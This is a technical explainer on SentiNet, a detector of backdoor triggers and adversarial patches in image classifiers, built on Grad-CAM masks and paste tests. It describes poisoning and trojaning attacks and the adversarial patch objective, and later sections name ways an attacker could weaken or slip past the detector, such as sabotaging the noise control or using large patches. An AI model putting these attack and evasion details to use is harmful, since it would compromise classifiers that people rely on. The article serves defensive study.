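# SentiNet: detecting backdoor triggers by pasting salient image regions onto clean images

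## What SentiNet detects and what it needs

SentiNet is a security check for image classifiers, the neural networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. While the classifier is in use, SentiNet tests each incoming image for a small pattern that an attacker has added to force a particular answer. Edward Chou, Florian Tramèr and Giancarlo Pellegrino published it in several versions between 2018 and 2020.

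In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to find and classify traffic signs on 8,612 photographs of US signs in three classes (stop, speed-limit and warning signs). They then trained a second network of the same design after adding photographs of stop signs that had a picture of a flower near the bottom, about the size of a Post-it note, and were labelled "speed limit". On ordinary photographs, the tampered network had an average accuracy of 90.2%, against 90.0% for the clean one. It classified 93.7% of the stop signs with the flower as speed-limit signs. The flower does not normally have this effect. In a rerun that accompanies the public code, Gu and colleagues found that a clean network made the same mistake on fewer than 1.5% of the altered signs. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and a tampered network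 classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

For each image, a classifier computes a score for every class, and a final step called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the confidence. For example, if the output is 0.90 for "stop", 0.07 for "speed limit" and 0.03 for "warning", the classifier predicts "stop" with confidence 0.90. High confidence doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct, as the Post-it photograph shows.

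The hidden response to the flower is a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that someone has planted in a model so that it outputs a class of the attacker's choosing when a certain pattern is present. The pattern is the trigger, and the attacker's chosen class is the target class. Gu and colleagues put this formally. Write $F_{adv}$ for the tampered model, $F^*$ for the model that honest training would have produced, and $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$ when image $x$ contains the trigger. Then for every such $x$,

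$$\arg\max F_{adv}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F^*(x),$$

where $l(x)$ is the class that the attacker has picked for that image. The attacker also has to satisfy a second condition: accuracy on the buyer's own validation images must reach whatever level the buyer demands. The flower network satisfies both. A buyer who tests it on held-out photographs will find nothing wrong, because none of those photographs has a flower on it. This is the reason for checking inputs at run time, when the trigger has to show itself if the attack is to happen at all.

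### Three attacks

SentiNet addresses three kinds of attack, which differ in how much of the model's history the attacker controls.

The flower attack is an example of data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies or alters part of the training data and the model learns the backdoor during ordinary training. For the road signs, Gu and colleagues used the dataset's bounding boxes to place the trigger on each sign and scale it to the sign's size. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, the attack succeeded even when altered images made up only 10% of the training set. Poisoning suits an attacker who trains the model for the victim, or who uploads a finished model to a public library for others to adapt.

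In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) assumed an attacker who downloads a finished model and has none of its training data. The attacker first chooses a shape for the trigger and finds a neuron that responds readily to pixels in that area. An optimizer then adjusts the pixels until the neuron fires strongly; in one illustration its value goes from 0.1 to 10. To make training data, the attacker starts from an average of many unrelated faces and uses similar optimization to produce a synthetic image for each class. The model assigns each image to its class with high confidence, even though the image seldom looks like the person. Finally, the attacker retrains the later layers on two versions of each image, a plain one with the correct label and one stamped with the trigger and labelled as the target. The attack takes minutes to hours, whereas the original training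 may have taken weeks.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to a face-recognition network, using a small, semi-transparent rectangle as the trigger. The trojaned network classified stamped photographs of Jennifer Lopez, Ridley Scott and Abigail Breslin as the actor A.J. Buckley, each with a confidence of at least 0.83. It still recognised Breslin and Buckley correctly in photographs without the stamp.

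An adversarial patch needs no tampering. It is a printed or pasted pattern that fools a model nobody has touched, and the best-known example comes from Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a banana on a table, which the standard image network VGG16 classified as a banana with 97% confidence. With their sticker lying on the same table, the network's answer was "toaster" with 99% confidence. To make the sticker they solved

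$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big].$$

Here $A$ applies a transformation $t$, such as rotation or resizing, to the patch $p$ and pastes it onto image $x$ at location $l$, and $\hat{y}$ is the target class. Because the average is over many images, locations and transformations, a patch scores well only if it works in nearly all of them.

Brown and colleagues also suggested why such patches exist. A photograph may contain several objects, but the training label names only one, so a network has to learn which object is most salient. A patch exploits this by being more salient to the network than any real object. A picture of an actual toaster, pasted in as a control, was much less effective than the patch.

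Backdoors and patches thus have different causes. Gu, Liu and colleagues make this distinction in *BadNets*, the 2019 journal version of the road-sign work. A backdoor attack compromises the model itself, whereas attacks on inputs alone assume a model that has not been tampered with. A defence that searches the weights for tampering should therefore find nothing in Brown's case.

### What the attacks have in common

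*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2020) sets the causes aside and focuses on two properties of the malicious pattern. The pattern is localized, meaning it occupies one small, contiguous part of the image. It is also universal, meaning the attacker can make it once and reuse it on almost any image, whatever its true class. The flower, the rectangle and the toaster sticker all fit this description reasonably well.

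Each of these properties makes one step of the detection possible. A program can cut the pattern out if it sits in one place, and a pattern that works on almost any image should still work when pasted onto a different one. The defender can then watch the attack succeed again on images whose correct classes are already known. Most ordinary objects do not behave like this. A dog's head may be the part of a photograph that most supports the answer "dog", but pasting a small cut-out of it onto a picture of a bus will not usually make the classifier answer "dog". Because the test depends on these properties, it is the same whether the pattern works because of poisoned data, altered weights or an optimizer applied to a model that hasn't been tampered with.

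The road-sign case shows that "universal" needs some care, though. Gu and colleagues reported the flower's success only on stop signs, so their figures establish that it works across many photographs of stop signs. A detector might well paste the flower onto a warning sign, and their figures don't show what would happen then.

Other attacks do not have both properties to begin with. The classic adversarial example changes every pixel of one image by an amount too small to notice, so there is no region to cut out. Attacks that use physical objects can also fall outside the scope. Brown and colleagues mention an earlier attack on face recognition that used printed glasses custom-made for the attacker's face. The glasses occupy one region of the picture, but their makers did not design them to work on anyone else.

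A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do and know. Here, a system uses a trained convolutional network (the usual type of image network, built from layers of small learned filters) to classify what its sensors pick up. The attacker tries to control the prediction by putting an object in the scene or a pattern in the image. The attacker may have altered the model beforehand, but at run time controls only a small region of each picture. Chou and colleagues did not require the pattern to be invisible. A person would often notice such a sticker, but many systems run with nobody looking, and an attacker can disguise a patch as decoration. They also assumed that the attacker knows exactly how SentiNet works, which is the right assumption for a published defence.

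### What the defender must have

SentiNet needs three things.

- **Access to the model's gradients.** A gradient measures how much an output would change if some quantity inside the network changed slightly. SentiNet uses gradients to locate the part of the image that most supports the prediction, by a method called Grad-CAM. In practice the defender must hold the model and be able to run calculations backwards through it. A remote service that returns only a class and a confidence is not enough.
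- **A clean set.** These are held-out images, free of triggers, onto which SentiNet pastes the region under suspicion. Chou and colleagues point out that deployed models often come with a set of test images. That is convenient, but a defender who distrusts the supplier of a model has some reason to distrust the supplier's images too, and would do better to collect the clean set independently.
- **An inert pattern.** This is a neutral filling, such as random noise, that SentiNet pastes in the same shape as the suspect region. It serves as a control. A large cut-out can change a prediction merely by covering up the object underneath, and the noise shows how much of the effect is due to covering alone.

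An attacker could sabotage that control by training the model to assign the inert pattern to the target class as well. The malicious region and the inert pattern would then have similar effects, so the comparison would be uninformative. Chou and colleagues answer that the defender can choose the pattern after training and check whether it affects the model. Random noise is even harder to sabotage because the attacker cannot know in advance which noise the defender will draw.

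SentiNet is attractive because of what the defender can do without. It does not use the training data, which a buyer of a finished model rarely has. It needs no examples of the attack, so in principle it can detect a trigger nobody has seen before. It also works without retraining the classifier or changing its weights.

SentiNet's defender fits a small statistical model to measurements from clean inputs to decide what counts as normal. This model takes only two numbers per image, and fitting it is trivial compared with training a neural network. Still, the original abstract's claim that SentiNet requires no training of a model is slightly too strong if taken literally.

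### The procedure in outline

SentiNet runs the incoming image through the classifier and records the predicted class. It finds the region that most supports this prediction and cuts it out. It pastes the region onto every image in the clean set and counts how often the classifier predicts that same class. It then pastes the inert pattern in the same shape onto the same images and records the classifier's average confidence. The count and the average confidence are the coordinates of a point, and SentiNet raises an alarm if the point lies beyond a boundary fitted to clean inputs. An alarm flags one image and does not remove a backdoor from the model. A long run without alarms does not prove that the model has no backdoor.

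Two rates describe how well such a detector works. The true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake. Chou and colleagues sometimes give the true negative rate instead of the false positive rate. This is the share of clean inputs the detector doesn't flag, or 100% minus the false positive rate.

The true and false positive rates have to be read together, since a detector that flagged every image would have a perfect true positive rate. How common attacks are also matters. As a made-up example, suppose 10 images in 10,000 carry a trigger, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It will catch 9 of the 10 attacks and raise about 500 false alarms, so an operator has to check more than 50 alarms for each real attack it catches. When attacks are rare, a small improvement in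 the false positive rate may help more than a large one in the true positive rate.

### Publication history

The name SentiNet covers more than one paper, and the differences matter when citing a result. Chou posted the first preprint on 2 December 2018, with the subtitle *Detecting Physical Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems*. It covered attacks confined to a visible portion of an image, whether they used adversarial examples or exploited poisoned or trojaned networks. Revised versions followed in March and May 2020, and the subtitle became *Detecting Localized Universal Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems*.

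SentiNet cannot distinguish a pattern that was in front of the camera from one added to the image file later. It doesn't need to, because it depends on the pattern being small and reusable.

A shorter paper under the new title appeared at a workshop held alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main conferences in computer security. The programme of IEEE's *3rd Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2020) lists the talk for 21 May and names three authors, Chou of Carnegie Mellon University, Tramèr of Stanford University and Pellegrino of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. The bibliographic record for Chou and colleagues lists the same three names and pages 48 to 54, which matches the workshop's limit of six pages of text and one of references.

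The limit left little room for results, so the workshop paper concentrates on adversarial patches and on attackers who try to evade the detector. It refers readers to the extended preprint for the experiments on poisoned and trojaned networks. Claims about how well SentiNet detects backdoors should therefore cite the preprint, even though the workshop paper is the one in the IEEE proceedings.

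## Finding the suspect region with Grad-CAM

Before SentiNet can paste a region onto clean images, it has to find the pixels to cut out. A heatmap for the predicted class marks the pixels that support the prediction, but it often covers too much. If a flower stuck to a stop sign makes the model predict "speed limit", the heatmap may include part of the sign as well as the flower. SentiNet therefore makes heatmaps for other classes that the picture may contain and uses them to trim the first one. In *SentiNet*, Algorithm 1 proposes the other classes and Algorithm 2 makes the masks.

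### Proposing other classes

Algorithm 1 takes the image, the predicted class and a number $k$. It cuts the image into segments, classifies each one, and drops those that the model assigns to the predicted class. From the remaining predictions, it keeps the $k$ classes with the highest confidence. Because the trigger occupies a small part of the image, some segments should contain the real object without it. For example, the model should classify the top half of the stop sign as "stop". It will probably classify a segment that includes the flower as "speed limit", so the algorithm drops that segment.

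Chou and colleagues divide the image into segments using selective search, a method for finding objects in photographs from *Selective Search for Object Recognition* (Uijlings, van de Sande and colleagues, 2013). It first divides the image into many small regions. For every pair of neighbouring regions, it computes a similarity from their colour, texture, size (so that small regions merge early) and how well one fills a gap in the other. It merges the most similar pair, recomputes the similarities around the new region, and repeats until one region covers the whole image. The box around each original or merged region is a candidate segment. Starting from $n$ regions, this takes $n-1$ merges and gives at most $2n-1$ boxes, ranging from small details to the whole image.

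No single measure of similarity suits every picture, so Uijlings and colleagues run the merging several times, with different colour spaces, measures and starting regions, and pool the boxes. One run gives about 360 boxes per image, the "fast" setting of 8 runs gives about 2,100, and the "quality" setting of 80 runs gives about 10,100. For each labelled object, they took the box that matched it best and divided the area the two share by the total area they cover. This overlap averaged 0.69 for a single run, 0.80 for the fast setting and 0.88 for the quality setting.

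SentiNet doesn't need the quality setting of selective search. Class proposal needs only one segment in which the real object is recognisable and the trigger is absent, not the tight boxes used to outline objects. The classifier also has to run on every segment, which adds to the time selective search takes. A single run or the fast setting is therefore the sensible starting point.

Chou and colleagues mention sliding windows as an alternative, in which a box of fixed size moves across the picture in regular steps. Selective search is the better choice for large photographs, because objects may have any size and position. In the comparison by Uijlings and colleagues, one sliding-window detector used about 100,000 windows per class and reached an average overlap of 0.83, lower than selective search's quality setting reached with a tenth as many boxes. Sliding windows are more suitable for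 small, tightly cropped images. On a 32×32 picture of a traffic sign, a 16×16 window that moves 8 pixels at a time gives only nine segments, and several of them will show much of the sign.

Chou and colleagues suggest setting $k$ slightly higher than the number of classes in a typical image. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has around 1.5 classes per image, so they set $k$ to 2. The margin is useful because a classifier must assign every segment to some class, even a segment of grass or sky, and occasionally does so with high confidence. If $k$ were 1, the class of such a segment could be the only one kept. A much larger $k$ would require more computation, since each extra class adds another mask for SentiNet to test on the whole clean set.

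An implementer should also remove duplicate classes before choosing the top $k$. Dozens of overlapping segments may all be classified as "stop", which could then fill all $k$ places.

### Computing the heatmap

A convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each one records how strongly one learned filter responds at each position in the image. In the last convolutional layers, the filters respond to fairly complex things such as parts of objects, and the grids still preserve the layout of the picture. The fully connected layers that often follow lose this layout. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) therefore built Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer.

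Write $A^m_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $m$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid, and $y^c$ for the model's score for class $c$ before softmax. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, which is the mean of the gradient over all its cells:

$$\alpha^c_m = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^m_{ij}}.$$

A positive weight means that a stronger response from that filter would raise the score for class $c$. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero:

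$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \alpha^c_m A^m\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(v) = \max(v, 0).$$

Suppose a layer has just two feature maps, each 2×2:

$$A^1 = \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{bmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

If the gradients for the first map are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, its weight is their mean, 0.5. If those for the second are −0.4, −0.2, −0.2 and 0, its weight is −0.2. The heatmap is then

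$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(0.5\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{bmatrix} - 0.2\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix}\right) = \mathrm{ReLU}\begin{bmatrix}-0.2&-0.2\\0&2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

All the support for class $c$ comes from the bottom right. The filter that produced the second map responded along the top, but its response counts against the class.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative cells are likely to belong to other classes. They tested the choice on ImageNet by drawing a box from each heatmap and comparing it with the object's true position. Without the ReLU, the error rate rose from about 60% to 75%.

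Using the score before softmax as $y^c$ also matters because SentiNet needs heatmaps for classes to which the model assigns almost no probability. On an attacked image, the target class may have a probability close to 1 and the true class a probability close to 0. Softmax is nearly flat there, so gradients taken after it would almost vanish.

An example from the original Grad-CAM paper suggests that the heatmaps can still locate objects after an attack changes the model's prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of the dog's breed fell to about $10^{-20}$, yet the heatmaps for the dog and the cat still marked the right animals. Unlike a sticker, the noise covered the whole image, so the example supports SentiNet only indirectly.

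### Turning the heatmap into a mask

The heatmap has the resolution of the feature maps, so SentiNet enlarges it to the size of the image. It then selects every pixel whose value is at least 15% of the maximum. In the 2×2 example, the maximum is 2 and the threshold is 0.3, so only the bottom-right cell passes. If the image is 8×8 pixels and each cell becomes a 4×4 block, the suspect region is the bottom-right quarter of the image.

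Selvaraju and colleagues had used the same 15% threshold for a different purpose, drawing boxes around whole objects. After applying it, they drew a box around the largest connected group of pixels. Grad-CAM tends to concentrate on the most distinctive part of an object. In one of their failed examples, it marked people's faces and missed their clothes. A low threshold suits their task because it recovers some of what Grad-CAM would otherwise miss.

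For a small trigger, a low threshold makes the mask more likely to cover the whole trigger but also lets in more of the surroundings. A high threshold gives a cleaner cut-out but may remove part of the trigger, and the pasted piece may then no longer work. Losing part of the trigger is arguably the worse mistake, because SentiNet has a control for oversized regions but none for incomplete triggers. Without evidence from the model in question, 15% is a reasonable default. A defender can get such evidence by making a few adversarial patches against the model and checking how much of each patch the mask covers at different thresholds.

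If every value in the weighted sum is negative or zero, the ReLU produces a heatmap of all zeros, whose maximum is 0. Code that keeps values greater than or equal to the threshold will then select the entire image, so it should treat such a heatmap as an empty mask instead.

### Subtracting the shared regions

Algorithm 2 computes a mask for the predicted class and one for each class that Algorithm 1 proposed, all on the same complete image. It subtracts each proposed class's mask from the predicted class's mask, leaving the pixels that support the prediction but not that proposed class.

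*SentiNet* illustrates this with a photograph of a face that carries a trigger. The first mask covers the trigger and part of the face. Including the face makes the cut-out larger without helping the detector. Given a segment without the trigger, the model predicts another identity, and the mask for that identity covers the face. SentiNet subtracts this mask from the first, which leaves mostly the trigger.

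In code, subtracting one mask from the other has to be a set difference. Suppose the mask for the prediction is 1, 1, 0 on three neighbouring pixels and the mask for the proposed class is 0, 1, 1. Ordinary subtraction gives 1, 0, −1, and the −1 would put an inverted pixel into the cut-out. A set difference gives the correct result, 1, 0, 0.

With $k = 2$, Algorithm 2 returns two subtracted masks and the original mask, so SentiNet tests three candidates. The original is worth keeping because subtraction can remove the trigger or leave almost nothing to test. If the model in the stop sign example also had a class "daisy", it might classify a segment showing only the flower as "daisy". The heatmap for "daisy" would mark the flower, and subtracting it would leave a piece of stop sign. On a clean photograph of a dog, the proposed class may be a similar breed whose heatmap covers the same animal,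 so subtraction would leave a thin rim or nothing at all.

Keeping the original mask also limits the damage when class proposal fails. If no segment leads to the true class, the subtracted masks may be useless, but the original mask is unaffected.

### When the heatmap is coarse

All of these steps work on a grid that may be much coarser than the trigger. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *SLAP*, which studies an attack that projects light onto stop signs. They built their own version of SentiNet and tested it as a defence for two traffic-sign classifiers. The last convolutional layer of both networks was only 4×4, so Grad-CAM produced masks made of large blocks, which they called unusable.

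These classifiers take 32×32-pixel images, so each cell of a 4×4 heatmap covers 8×8, or 64, pixels. A 3×3 trigger has 9 pixels. If the trigger lies within a single cell and the heatmap marks only that cell, the trigger makes up 9/64, or 14%, of the suspect region, and the other 86% is ordinary image content.

That is the favourable case. Of the 900 positions a 3×3 trigger can occupy in a 32×32 image, 576 lie within one cell, 288 span two, and 36 span four. If the heatmap marks all four, the suspect region covers a quarter of the image and the trigger's share falls to 3.5%. The heatmap may also highlight neighbouring cells that the trigger doesn't touch, because each value in a late layer depends on a much larger part of the image than the block it stands for.

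The trigger's share of the region also depends heavily on how the map is enlarged. The 14% figure assumes that each cell becomes a plain block, but many programs use bilinear interpolation, which blends each cell into its neighbours. If a single cell away from the border of the 4×4 map is active and the 15% threshold is applied after enlarging, 156 pixels pass instead of 64, and the trigger's share falls to 6%. Raising the threshold to 50% reduces the region to 52 pixels, but if the trigger sits in a corner of the cell, 3 of its 9 pixels are lost. Applying the threshold first and then enlarging the mask as plain blocks avoids this blending.

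Coarse cells also harm subtraction. Suppose the cell with the trigger also contains a letter of the word "STOP". If the heatmap for "stop" marks that cell, subtraction removes all 64 of its pixels, including the trigger. On a finer grid, the trigger and the letter would fall into different cells.

A coarse grid can also miss a pattern completely. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM failed to mark bicycles in one photograph, and suggested that a 14×14 map was too coarse for such thin shapes. Grad-CAM could miss a trigger made of thin lines for the same reason. Chou and colleagues also described the map's resolution as a problem, and SentiNet scored lower on the road-sign detector.

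Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, measured the problem on larger images. They planted backdoors in three ImageNet classifiers, using square triggers of different sizes, and ran seven explanation methods on 100 test images. For each stamped image, they drew a box around the area that the method marked. They reported the overlap between this box and the true trigger, calculated as their shared area divided by the total area they cover. They also reported the recovery rate, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly once the original pixels replace everything inside the box.

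The table gives results for triggers in the bottom-right corner. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the Grad-CAM heatmap by multiplying it by a pixel-level map of gradients.

| Model | Trigger (pixels) | Grad-CAM: overlap | Grad-CAM: recovery | Guided Grad-CAM: overlap | Guided Grad-CAM: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20×20 | 0.26 | 63% | 0.63 | 88% |
| VGG-16 | 40×40 | 0.17 | 13% | 0.37 | 45% |
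| ResNet-50 | 20×20 | 0.16 | 100% | 0.62 | 82% |
| ResNet-50 | 40×40 | 0.59 | 100% | 0.80 | 98% |
| AlexNet | 20×20 | 0.35 | 49% | 0.53 | 82% |
| AlexNet | 40×40 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.45 | 64% |

The low overlaps have two causes. On ResNet-50, Lin and colleagues found that the marked area covered the whole trigger and much of the image around it. A 20×20 trigger has 400 pixels, so an overlap of 0.16 implies a box of about 2,500 pixels, 84% of them benign. With the 40×40 trigger, the overlap rises to 0.59 because a larger trigger fills more of the cells it touches. On VGG-16 and AlexNet, Grad-CAM marked only a small area inside the trigger, and the part outside the box was often enough to activate the backdoor.

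The ResNet-50 error is probably less serious for SentiNet, because the cut-out contains the entire trigger and the inert pattern gives some indication of how much the surplus pixels matter. The VGG-16 error is more worrying, because SentiNet may paste only a fragment of the trigger. It is hard to judge how serious this is from the recovery rate, which depends on whether the rest of the trigger still works in the original image. SentiNet depends on whether the fragment works when pasted onto other images, which Lin and colleagues didn't test. They also drew their boxes with an edge detector, so the boxes aren't the masks that a 15% threshold would give.

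Whether the heatmap marks the right region may depend on the attack as well as the network. In an example from *SentiNet*, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 correctly marked a toaster patch placed on a photograph of a dog. But *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that for one kind of backdoor, the hottest region on convolutional networks misses the trigger even when the attack succeeds.

### Getting a finer heatmap

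The simplest remedy is to take the heatmap from a different layer. Chou and colleagues describe taking theirs from the model's final pooling layer, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer. On VGG-16, with its usual input of 224×224 pixels, the last convolutional layer gives a 14×14 map in which each cell spans 16×16 pixels. The pooling layer after it reduces the map to 7×7, so each cell covers four times the area. An implementer who can choose should normally use the convolutional layer.

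Even earlier layers give maps with more cells. In the 32×32 example, an 8×8 map would have cells of 4×4 pixels, and a 3×3 trigger inside one of them would fill 56% of it. However, the published evidence seems to conflict on whether earlier layers give better heatmaps. When Selvaraju and colleagues made heatmaps for "tiger cat" at different depths of AlexNet and VGG-16, the heatmaps got steadily worse towards the earlier layers. *Explainability Matters* (2021) reports that, in a backdoored chest X-ray classifier, the heatmap from a middle layer located the trigger more precisely than the one from the last layer, despite some stray marks.

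The two findings are compatible because the heatmaps had to locate different things. Recognising a cat requires features that only the late layers compute, but a trigger can be a simple arrangement of pixels that earlier filters already respond to. *Explainability Matters* gives much the same explanation. This explanation may not apply to adversarial patches, which can look more like an object to the network. SentiNet also needs sensible heatmaps for the clean inputs used to fit its decision boundary, and a middle layer that suits triggers could make those heatmaps worse. The last convolutional layer is therefore still the better default, but an earlier one is worth trying when the final map is as small as 4×4.

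Another option is Grad-CAM++, a later variant that replaces the plain mean of the gradients with a weighted one, which helps when several objects of the same class appear in a picture. Lovisotto and colleagues say that SentiNet uses Grad-CAM++, although the formulas in *SentiNet* are those of plain Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ may distribute the heat more accurately, but it works on the same feature maps, so a 4×4 layer still produces a heatmap with only sixteen cells.

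Guided Grad-CAM adds detail, and in tests by Lin and colleagues it improved both overlap and recovery rate on VGG-16. On ResNet-50 it raised the overlap for the small trigger from 0.16 to 0.62 but lowered the recovery rate from 100% to 82%, evidently because the tighter box left out something important. These results support using it where plain Grad-CAM marks too little, as on VGG-16, and being cautious where plain Grad-CAM already covers the trigger.

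Lovisotto and colleagues solved their problem with XRAI, which works at the resolution of the input. The method, described in *XRAI* (2019), starts from integrated gradients, which give each pixel a share of the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a baseline image, such as a black one. These values are unreliable for single pixels but more meaningful when summed over a region. XRAI therefore divides the image into segments along its visible edges, using the same algorithm that supplies the starting regions for selective search. It then starts with an empty mask and repeatedly adds the segment that contributes most per unit of area.

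XRAI suits a sticker with a clear outline, since the sticker's edge is likely to become the edge of a segment. A semi-transparent trigger, like the rectangle on the celebrity photographs, may have no clear edge for a segment to follow. XRAI also takes more computation than Grad-CAM, because integrated gradients require many gradient calculations per image, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass for each class.

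For a network with a 4×4 final map, XRAI is the only one of these replacements documented in a working version of SentiNet. For a network whose final map is 14×14 or finer, plain Grad-CAM takes less compute and produced the original results. Anyone who reports a SentiNet score should state which method produced the masks, because different masks can give different results on the same attack.

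## Pasting the region onto clean images

Grad-CAM and the subtraction step usually produce three suspect regions. A heatmap cannot show whether any of them is malicious, because a dog's face in an ordinary photograph produces a hot area just as a sticker does. Algorithm 3 in *SentiNet* therefore pastes each region onto every image in the clean set and measures how the classifier responds.

### Making the test images

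Write $x$ for the input, $m$ for the mask (1 on the selected pixels and 0 elsewhere) and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the clean images. The test image made from $x_i$ is

$$x_i^R = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot x_i,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the mask, the test image has the input's pixels, and outside it has the clean image's. Take a row of four pixels. If the input is 9, 9, 2, 3, the mask is 1, 1, 0, 0 and the clean image is 5, 6, 7, 8, the result is 9, 9, 7, 8.

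The formula keeps the region at its original coordinates, and an implementation should do the same because a backdoor trigger can stop working when moved. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Their trigger, a 3×3 black-and-grey square near the bottom right corner, had an attack success rate of 100% in its usual place but below 50% when moved by two or three pixels. If SentiNet pasted regions at random positions, a trigger like this could look harmless. Adversarial patches are less sensitive to position because their makers optimize them over many positions, so the original coordinates suit both kinds of attack.

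Any processing after the paste carries the same risk. Li and colleagues proposed flipping the whole image, or shrinking and padding it, as a defence. On one network, flipping cut the attack success rate from 100% to 1.1%, and shrinking and padding cut it to 1.6%. In SentiNet, these changes would hide the trigger from the detector, so code should bring the clean images to the classifier's input size first and paste the region last.

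A common shortcut in code is to treat every zero in the cut-out as transparent. Black pixels also have the value zero, so the shortcut would remove the black parts of a black-and-grey trigger. Using the mask, as in the formula, avoids this.

### The fooled rate

SentiNet runs the classifier $f$ on all the test images and counts how many of them it assigns to $y$, the class it predicted for the input. Dividing by the number of clean images gives the fooled rate:

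$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^R) = y\big].$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the classifier outputs $y$ and 0 otherwise. Algorithm 3 returns the plain count, which gives the same information as long as $N$ is fixed.

The text of the workshop version of *SentiNet* describes the count more loosely, as the number of times the region changes the classification. Suppose the model classifies a stop sign with a flower on it as "speed limit". If SentiNet pastes the flower onto a warning sign and the model outputs "stop", the classification has changed, but not to "speed limit", the class that made the flower suspicious. The algorithm does not count such cases, and an implementation should follow the algorithm, because covering part of an image can change the classification to almost any class, whereas a trigger changes it to one particular class.

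A small benign region seldom has this effect, so a high fooled rate is good evidence that a small region is malicious, but much weaker evidence that a large one is. If a dog fills half the frame of a close-up photograph, the mask covers most of the dog, and the pasted region hides the middle of each clean image. The resulting images show a large dog surrounded by a strip of street or kitchen, and the classifier correctly labels most of them "dog". A detector that used only the fooled rate would flag the original photograph as an attack.

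A low fooled rate doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the mask may have cut off part of the trigger. In *BELT*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) suggest this as one reason SentiNet missed backdoors that they had trained to ignore incomplete triggers.

### The average confidence

The control for covering is the same test with the inert pattern $p$ in place of the region's content:

$$x_i^P = m \odot p + (1 - m) \odot x_i.$$

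The average confidence is the mean of the classifier's highest class probability on these images:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_c \Pr(c \mid x_i^P).$$

If there are four clean images and the highest probabilities are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, the average confidence is 0.75. The pattern probably covered something important in the last image and little that mattered in the others.

The confidence is more informative than the rate at which the noise leads to class $y$, because confidence falls when the original objects disappear, whatever class the model then chooses. Subtracting the noise's rate from the fooled rate wouldn't solve the problem of the dog. Noise in the shape of a dog almost never makes a classifier predict "dog", so the subtraction would barely change the fooled rate.

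The average confidence depends on the mask's shape and position, the clean set, the filling and the model, but not on the content of the suspect region. Two regions with the same mask therefore have the same average confidence, even if one is a trigger and the other is a piece of lawn. In effect, the average measures the region's size, adjusted for how much the covered part of the picture matters to the classifier. A region in a corner usually hides background and leaves the confidence high, while a region of the same size in the centre may hide the object.

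Each suspect region needs its own counter and running sum. The pseudocode for Algorithm 3 shows only one of each, although the accompanying text describes a test for each region. If a program used a single sum for three masks, each tested on 100 clean images, and then divided by 100 as in the last step of the pseudocode, the "average" could be as high as 3.

### Four regions on the plot

SentiNet plots each region with average confidence on the horizontal axis and fooled rate on the vertical axis. The made-up numbers below show where four typical regions would fall. The two small regions share a mask, as do the two large ones.

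| Region | Share of the image | Fooled rate | Average confidence | Place on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trigger, such as the flower | 3% | 0.94 | 0.91 | top right |
| Small benign detail, such as a dog's ear | 3% | 0.02 | 0.91 | bottom right |
| Large benign object, such as a whole dog | 50% | 0.85 | 0.35 | top left |
| Large malicious patch | 50% | 0.96 | 0.35 | top left |

With the flower pasted on, the classifier labels 94 of 100 clean images "speed limit", including any that already had that label. With noise in the shape of the flower, the classifier is still 91% confident on average, so the objects in the clean images are still visible. The result must therefore come from the content of the region rather than from covering the objects. SentiNet looks for regions that produce the same label on most clean images, while noise of the same shape leaves the classifier's confidence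 high.

The dog's ear covers just as little of the image, but pasting it onto a picture of a bus or a chair isn't enough to change the model's prediction. Most small regions from clean photographs should fall near it at the bottom right of the plot.

The whole dog has a high fooled rate and a low average confidence. When noise covers half of each clean image, the classifier recognises little, so a complete dog in the same place determines the answer. A large region without a recognisable object, such as a stretch of sky, would hide as much of the image but produce class $y$ less often, so it would fall at the bottom left.

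The large malicious patch overrides the rest of the image, and it might do so even if the original objects were still visible. The test cannot show this, because a region that covers half the picture hides the objects that would compete with it. The patch's fooled rate is slightly higher than the dog's, but close-ups of other real objects could easily reach 0.96 too, so SentiNet cannot reliably tell the large patch from a large object. Because the decision boundary has to accept ordinary close-ups, it will also accept many large patches.

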